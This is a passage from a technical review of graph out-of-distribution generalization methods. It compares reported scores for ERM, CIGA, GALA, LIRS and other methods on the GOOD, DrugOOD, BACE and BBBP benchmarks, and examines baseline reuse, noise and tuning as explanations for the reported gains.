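| Above by more than ERM's standard deviation | 2 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 2 of 18 |

On GOOD-HIV by size, only EQuAD and LIRS, both from the same research group, beat ERM by more than ERM's standard deviation of 2.37 points. EQuAD leads by 4.3 points and LIRS by 6.7. If each average comes from at least four runs, the standard errors of these leads are at most about 1.2 and 1.4 points, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain the leads.

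The choice of network might explain part of LIRS's 6.7-point lead over ERM on GOOD-HIV. Yao and colleagues did not rerun ERM on these splits. They took the scores for ERM, IRM, V-REx and GroupDRO from GOOD, and those for DIR, GSAT, GREA and CIGA from the paper that introduced AIA, another method in the comparison. On GOOD-HIV, GOOD's ERM used a three-layer GIN with an averaging readout and a *virtual node*, an extra node connected to all the others, while LIRS used a four-layer GIN with an adding readout. LIRS also had a much wider search over settings and, on GOOD-Motif, may have had access to the true motif nodes.

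Other papers reuse the same scores, so their agreement about ERM is not independent confirmation. The results table in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* has the same means and standard deviations for ERM, IRM, GroupDRO and V-REx on all four splits. Zeng and Gan's table also has the 2022 means for ERM.

Reported scores for the same method can differ widely between papers. On GOOD-HIV split by size, GREA scores 60.7% in Yao and colleagues' table and 52.8% in Zeng and Gan's. That difference is larger than LIRS's lead over ERM. AIA scores 61.6% in one table and 56.3% in the other. On GOOD-Motif with unfamiliar bases, V-REx scores 71.5% in the GOOD paper and 40.5% in Zeng and Gan's table.

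Zeng and Gan's own method, MPAIACL, builds on AIA by pushing its representations of stable and environmental features further apart. On GOOD-HIV by size, it is the only one of their 13 alternatives that beats ERM, with 60.4% against 59.9%, but this lead is negligible because MPAIACL's standard deviation is 4 points. On GOOD-Motif by size, it leads by 12 points.

Their table also includes GALA, which scored 58.8% on GOOD-HIV split by size, slightly below ERM, and 55.0% on GOOD-Motif with unfamiliar bases, 14 points below ERM. On graphs made from digits in unfamiliar colours, it scored 53.3%, compared with 28.6% for ERM. Another group therefore also found that GALA does well on colour shortcuts, but not on the structural shifts.

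A better network may help more than any of these methods. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, compared three networks on four of GOOD's covariate-shift splits: GOOD-Motif by size and by base, coloured digits, and sentences by length. One was a GIN with a virtual node, which passes messages between neighbours. Another used *attention*, which lets every node draw on every other node with learned weights. The third, GPS, adds the results of message passing and attention in each layer:

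new X = MLP( message passing(X) + attention(X) ),

where X contains all the node vectors and MLP is a small ordinary network.

GPS generally did best, and where the network with only attention did better, the difference was small. Both networks generalized better than GIN even when they used only ERM, including in one comparison where GIN used Deep Coral or DANN. Niv and Rabin conclude that the choice of network sometimes matters more than the choice of method.

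They also measured the distance between each network's representations of familiar and shifted test graphs, and how well the network separated the classes across both sets. GPS generally did best on these measures too.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GIN on GOOD-Motif, because Niv and Rabin's GIN includes a virtual node. Gui and colleagues had removed the virtual node for that dataset after finding that it interfered with training. Niv and Rabin also did not test GOOD-HIV, so their results do not show whether GPS would close the gap on small molecules.

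A weak network can greatly affect comparisons with ordinary training (ERM). On GOOD-Motif's concept shift, SCARCE beat ERM by almost 17 points, but both used a GCN, with which ERM scored 53.0%. Gui and colleagues had already reached 81.4% in 2022 using ERM with a GIN, on what appears to be the same split (by base).

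## Drug and molecule data: how reported gains change from paper to paper

Drug discovery is the most common intended application in these papers, because a model trained on known compounds has to make predictions about new ones. Several papers test the same methods on similar drug data, so readers can compare a method's gain over ERM across papers.

The main benchmark is DrugOOD, whose data come from ChEMBL, a database of laboratory measurements on drug-like molecules. The classifier predicts whether a molecule binds to a target, usually a protein. Each dataset derives its labels from one kind of measurement. IC50 is the concentration at which a compound halves the target's activity, EC50 is the concentration that produces half of a compound's maximum effect, and Ki describes how tightly an inhibitor binds.

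DrugOOD separates training molecules from test molecules by assay (the laboratory test they come from), scaffold (their ring system), or size (their number of atoms). Scores are ROC-AUC.

### How much of the gap CIGA closes

Chen and colleagues (2022) used three IC50 datasets with 21,519 to 36,597 training molecules. They trained each method five times with a four-layer GIN and used random environments for IRM and V-REx.

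| Method | Assay | Scaffold | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.79% | 68.85% | 66.70% |
| IRM | 72.12% | 68.69% | 66.54% |
| V-REx | 72.05% | 68.92% | 66.33% |
| ASAP | 70.51% | 66.19% | 64.12% |
| DIR | 68.25% | 63.91% | 60.40% |
| CNC | 72.40% | 67.24% | 65.79% |
| CIGAv1 | 72.71% | 69.04% | 67.24% |
| CIGAv2 | 73.17% | 69.70% | 67.78% |
| In-distribution oracle | 85.56% | 84.71% | 85.83% |

CIGAv2 has the best score on all three splits, but its leads over ERM are small. On the size split, the share of the gap between ERM and the oracle that it closes is

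(67.78 − 66.70) / (85.83 − 66.70) = 1.08 / 19.13 ≈ 6%.

The share is 10% on the assay split and 5% on the scaffold split. DIR widens the gap on the size split by a third. Random starting weights could explain CIGAv2's lead on the size split, which is less than twice its standard error, but are unlikely to explain its lead on the assay split, which is about six times its standard error.

The oracle's score is an imperfect upper bound, so the 6% is a rough guide. Shuffling the data changes the test molecules as well as the training molecules, and the molecules in the shifted test set may be harder to classify. Shuffling also puts molecules similar to the test molecules into the training set, such as compounds with the same scaffold from the same assay. The oracle can use correlations that hold only within one assay, which an invariant classifier must ignore. Even a perfect invariant classifier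 might therefore score below the oracle.

The oracle's score can also be too low. On the graphs made from coloured digits, it was 62.1%, well below the roughly 75% that the digits alone allow. On a dataset of Twitter messages, CIGAv2 scored 64.5%, slightly above the oracle's 64.2%.

Chen and colleagues also trained on molecules from the largest assay alone, which leaves only one environment. ERM's score fell from 71.8% to 63.3%, while CIGAv2 scored 64.3%. CIGAv2's lead of 1.0 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.3. Removing the other assays lowered ERM's score by 8.5 points, far more than CIGA gained in either experiment, although some of that drop must come from having fewer molecules. CIGA also trained more slowly, taking 46 seconds for one pass through the scaffold data, compared with 8 for ERM.

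### An average that depends on coloured digits

In the 2023 paper that introduced GALA, Chen and colleagues replaced the IC50 data with six smaller DrugOOD datasets, three based on EC50 and three on Ki. Each has between 2,743 and 8,605 training molecules. The comparison also includes a dataset of sentences and one of coloured digits. In this comparison, "CIGA" refers to the first version of that method.

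| Method | Six drug datasets, average | Sentences | Coloured digits | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.54% | 81.54% | 21.56% | 65.79% |
| CIGA | 70.80% | 82.93% | 15.83% | 65.45% |
| GALA | 72.76% | 83.60% | 68.94% | 73.64% |

GALA leads ERM by 7.9 points on average, but three quarters of this lead comes from the digits:

1. Over eight datasets, GALA's leads add up to 8 × 7.85 = 62.8 points.
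2. The digits account for 68.94 − 21.56 = 47.4 of these points.
3. The other seven datasets share the remaining 15.4 points, which is 2.2 points each.

The 2022 average also depended heavily on the digits. CIGAv2 led ERM by 6.5 points over six datasets, but by only 1.7 points without the digits. The digit results show that both methods can reduce the harm from a strong colour shortcut deliberately built into the data, but they provide little evidence about molecules.

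GALA's lead over ERM on the six drug datasets also averages 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so random starting weights are unlikely to explain it. The lead ranges from 0.8 to 3.8 points, and GALA closes about 13% of the gap to the oracle.

CIGA averages 0.3 points below ERM when the digits are included and 0.4 points above it when they are not. On the drug data alone, CIGA leads ERM by 0.3 points, which is no more than the lead of V-REx with random environments, which averaged 70.89%. Random environments give V-REx nothing systematic to learn from, so leads of this size are best treated as noise.

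The other graph methods did worse. GREA and DisC trailed ERM on all six drug datasets, while MoleOOD trailed it on five and GIL on four. Yang and colleagues had reported that MoleOOD beat an ordinary GIN on all three splits of their drug data. In the new comparison, it averaged 65.2%, more than 5 points below ERM.

### Another group repeats the comparison

In December 2025, *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* reported new scores for ERM and six earlier methods on the same six drug datasets, again with five runs each. It comes from a different research group, at the University of Maryland, but its method, RIG, uses GALA's contrastive loss. The table compares the averages from the two papers. CAL is another method that tries to separate causal from shortcut features. The 2023 figures for CIGA are for its first version, and the 2025 figures are for its second.

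| Method | 2023 average | Lead over ERM | 2025 average | Lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | not applicable | 68.3% | not applicable |
| GREA | 67.3% | −3.2 | 66.8% | −1.5 |
| GSAT | 69.8% | −0.7 | 70.3% | +2.0 |
| GIL | 68.9% | −1.6 | 70.3% | +2.0 |
| CAL | 70.4% | −0.1 | 70.9% | +2.6 |
| CIGA | 70.8% | +0.3 | 70.6% | +2.3 |
| GALA | 72.8% | +2.2 | 72.4% | +4.1 |
| RIG | not tested | not applicable | 72.9% | +4.6 |

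GSAT, GIL and CAL all moved from below ERM to above it, mainly because ERM's average fell by 2.2 points. More than half of that fall comes from the assay split of the EC50 data, where ERM scored 76.4% in 2023 and 69.3% in 2025, a difference of more than five standard errors. Random starting weights cannot plausibly explain this, so the baseline's training or tuning must have changed. GALA's lead over ERM on this dataset grew from 1.1 to 7.1 points, although its own score fell by about a point.

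GALA's scores were much more stable, differing by at most 1.1 points between the two papers on any of the six datasets, so a second group has confirmed how well GALA performs. Its lead over ERM is less certain, because GALA's 2025 average would be 1.9 points ahead instead of 4.1 if measured against the stronger ERM baseline of 2023. RIG's lead of 0.5 points over GALA is about as large as its standard error.

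### BACE and BBBP in both directions

Two smaller molecule datasets, BACE and BBBP, show how much the direction of a size shift can matter. BACE labels record whether a molecule inhibits the human enzyme β-secretase 1, and BBBP labels record whether it can pass from the blood into the brain.

For the main results in their 2025 paper on LIRS, Yao and colleagues trained on large molecules and tested on small ones. They reversed the direction in a further experiment.

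| Method | BACE, large to small | BACE, small to large | BBBP, large to small | BBBP, small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.60% | 76.31% | 78.29% | 87.31% |
| IRM | 83.12% | 79.44% | 77.56% | 88.77% |
| V-REx | 82.55% | 76.38% | 78.76% | 84.20% |
| GREA | 83.15% | 77.46% | 77.34% | 86.18% |
| GSAT | 82.45% | 72.29% | 75.63% | 87.46% |
| CIGA | 83.95% | 77.89% | 65.98% | 87.94% |
| AIA | 85.11% | 78.62% | 81.03% | 89.18% |
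| EQuAD | 86.41% | 82.34% | 80.82% | 88.65% |
| LIRS | 88.77% | 84.62% | 82.19% | 90.24% |

ERM scored higher on small test molecules in BACE and on large ones in BBBP. If unfamiliar local patterns in large graphs were the main problem, training on small molecules and testing on large ones should be harder than the reverse in both datasets. But the comparison has no in-distribution score for either direction, so the scores may differ only because one size of test molecule is easier to classify in each dataset.

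The ranking also depends on whether the test molecules are small or large. IRM trails ERM slightly when they are small and beats it on both datasets when they are large. On BBBP, V-REx goes from 0.5 points ahead of ERM with small test molecules to 3.1 points behind with large ones. CIGA's result on BBBP changes the most, from 12.3 points behind ERM to 0.6 points ahead.

The direction of the shift may not have caused CIGA's reversal. As with their GOOD scores, Yao and colleagues copied CIGA's BBBP scores from the AIA paper and ERM's from the GOOD paper. (GOOD does not include BBBP, so the true origin of the ERM score is unclear.) They created the reversed split themselves, so its scores must come from new runs. CIGA's low score on the scaffold split of BBBP, 64.9% against 68.1% for ERM, comes from the same source as its 66.0%. On BACE, where Yao and colleagues appear to have run CIGA themselves,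 it was slightly ahead of ERM in both directions. The 12-point deficit could therefore reflect poorly tuned or unsuccessful runs in the earlier paper. A hostile re-test is an unlikely explanation, because Yongqiang Chen, who led the work on CIGA and GALA, also co-wrote the LIRS paper.

LIRS has the highest score in every column and beats ERM by 2.9 to 8.3 points. Each of its averages comes from four runs. On BBBP, both leads over ERM are less than twice their standard error. The leads on BACE are clearer, especially for the small-to-large shift.

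The test sets are also small, with 151 molecules for BACE and about 200 for BBBP. If half the BACE test molecules were active, the measured score of a classifier with a true ROC-AUC of 84% would vary by about 3 points between random test sets of this size. The difference between two methods' scores varies less, because both classify the same molecules, but gaps of one or two points are still too small to rank them.

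On the scaffold split of BACE, FLAG ranked second to LIRS, scoring 80.4% compared with 75.1% for ERM. FLAG does not look for an invariant subgraph.

### Data, settings and changes to the methods

Whether CIGA beats ERM on size splits can depend on the choice of data alone, so a paper that reported only one kind of measurement could reach either conclusion. On these splits, CIGA's first version beat ERM by 0.5 points with IC50 labels and by 2.5 points with EC50 labels, but trailed it by 2.2 points with Ki labels. The EC50 and Ki scores come from the same paper and the same type of network. In the 2025 comparison, CIGA's second version again beat ERM on the EC50 size split and trailed it on the Ki one, although its Ki score varied widely between runs.

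Differences in backbone, the basic GNN underneath each method, explain less here than they do on GOOD. Chen and colleagues kept the four-layer GIN with a sum readout for the drug data, but in 2023 they changed how CIGA selects the subgraph. A small network scored the bonds, the classifier received the original atom features instead of the selector's mixed vectors, and low-scoring bonds stayed in the molecule with reduced weight instead of being removed. Scores reported for "CIGA" in two papers can therefore come from noticeably different models.

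The selector alone did not help on the six drug datasets. A GNN with the 2023 selector and only the ordinary classification loss averaged 69.5%, about one percentage point below plain ERM. Adding CIGA's contrastive loss raised the average to 70.8%, and adding GALA's instead raised it to 72.8%. Any improvement on drug molecules therefore came from the contrastive loss, whereas on the two-piece graphs the selector provided most of CIGA's improvement when the motif was the more reliable piece.

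Tuning favoured the newer methods. For GALA, Chen and colleagues considered 28 combinations of penalty weight, assistant model and pairing method, not counting the choice of how often to repeat rare examples. They considered seven penalty weights for CIGA, while ERM had no penalty weight to tune.

GALA's settings also cast some doubt on why it works. The argument for GALA requires an assistant model whose mistakes or clusters reveal how the spurious part varies. Chen and colleagues report that the assistant's representations matched the true environments poorly on the EC50 data, which they attribute to the large number of environments in DrugOOD. They found that grouping molecules by the assistant's predicted label generally worked better than clustering, but they used clusters for the assay split of the EC50 data and the size split of the Ki data, the two datasets on which GALA's lead over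 ERM was smallest. The gains elsewhere could come from a useful contrastive penalty, even if the assistant does not recover the environments.

### Whether these molecules have a small invariant part

In the 2022 experiments, Chen and colleagues used validation performance to choose the fraction of bonds kept as the rationale. They tried ten values between 0.1 and 0.9 and settled on 0.8 for the drug data, which suggests that a small functional group was not enough. A typical molecule in the size split has about 31 atoms and 33 bonds, so the rationale kept about 27 bonds, including much of the scaffold. Binding may depend on most of the molecule, or the selector may have been too unreliable to discard more. Either way, the experiment hardly tested whether one small group is enough to classify a molecule.

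The assay split has a further problem because these datasets belong to DrugOOD's *ligand-based* task, in which the classifier receives the molecule (the ligand) but no description of the protein. If two assays test different proteins, the same molecule can bind in one assay and not in the other. No part of the molecule then has the same relation to the label in both assays, so the causal model with C, S and E does not apply. Even a classifier with a perfect model of binding could not reliably predict the label without knowing which protein the test assay used.

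Labels in BBBP probably depend on the whole molecule. Small, fat-soluble molecules generally pass into the brain more easily than large or strongly charged ones. Size is then one of the causes of the label, but CIGA's model assigns changes in size to the spurious part. A method that removed all information about size would lose a useful predictor. That loss might have contributed to CIGA's poor result on small BBBP molecules, but it does not explain why CIGA slightly beat ERM on large ones. It also does not fit the results for LIRS, which tries to remove spurious features and still had the best scores in both directions.

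Chen and colleagues attribute the inconsistent gains of CIGA and other earlier methods to cases those methods cannot handle. CIGA, for instance, requires the invariant part to vary less than the spurious part among molecules with the same label. Yao and colleagues argue that direct methods stop after learning some of the invariant features. Both explanations could be right, but the main evidence for each comes from synthetic graphs, where the researchers know the invariant part. Nobody has marked it in the drug datasets, so a better score there cannot show which explanation is correct.
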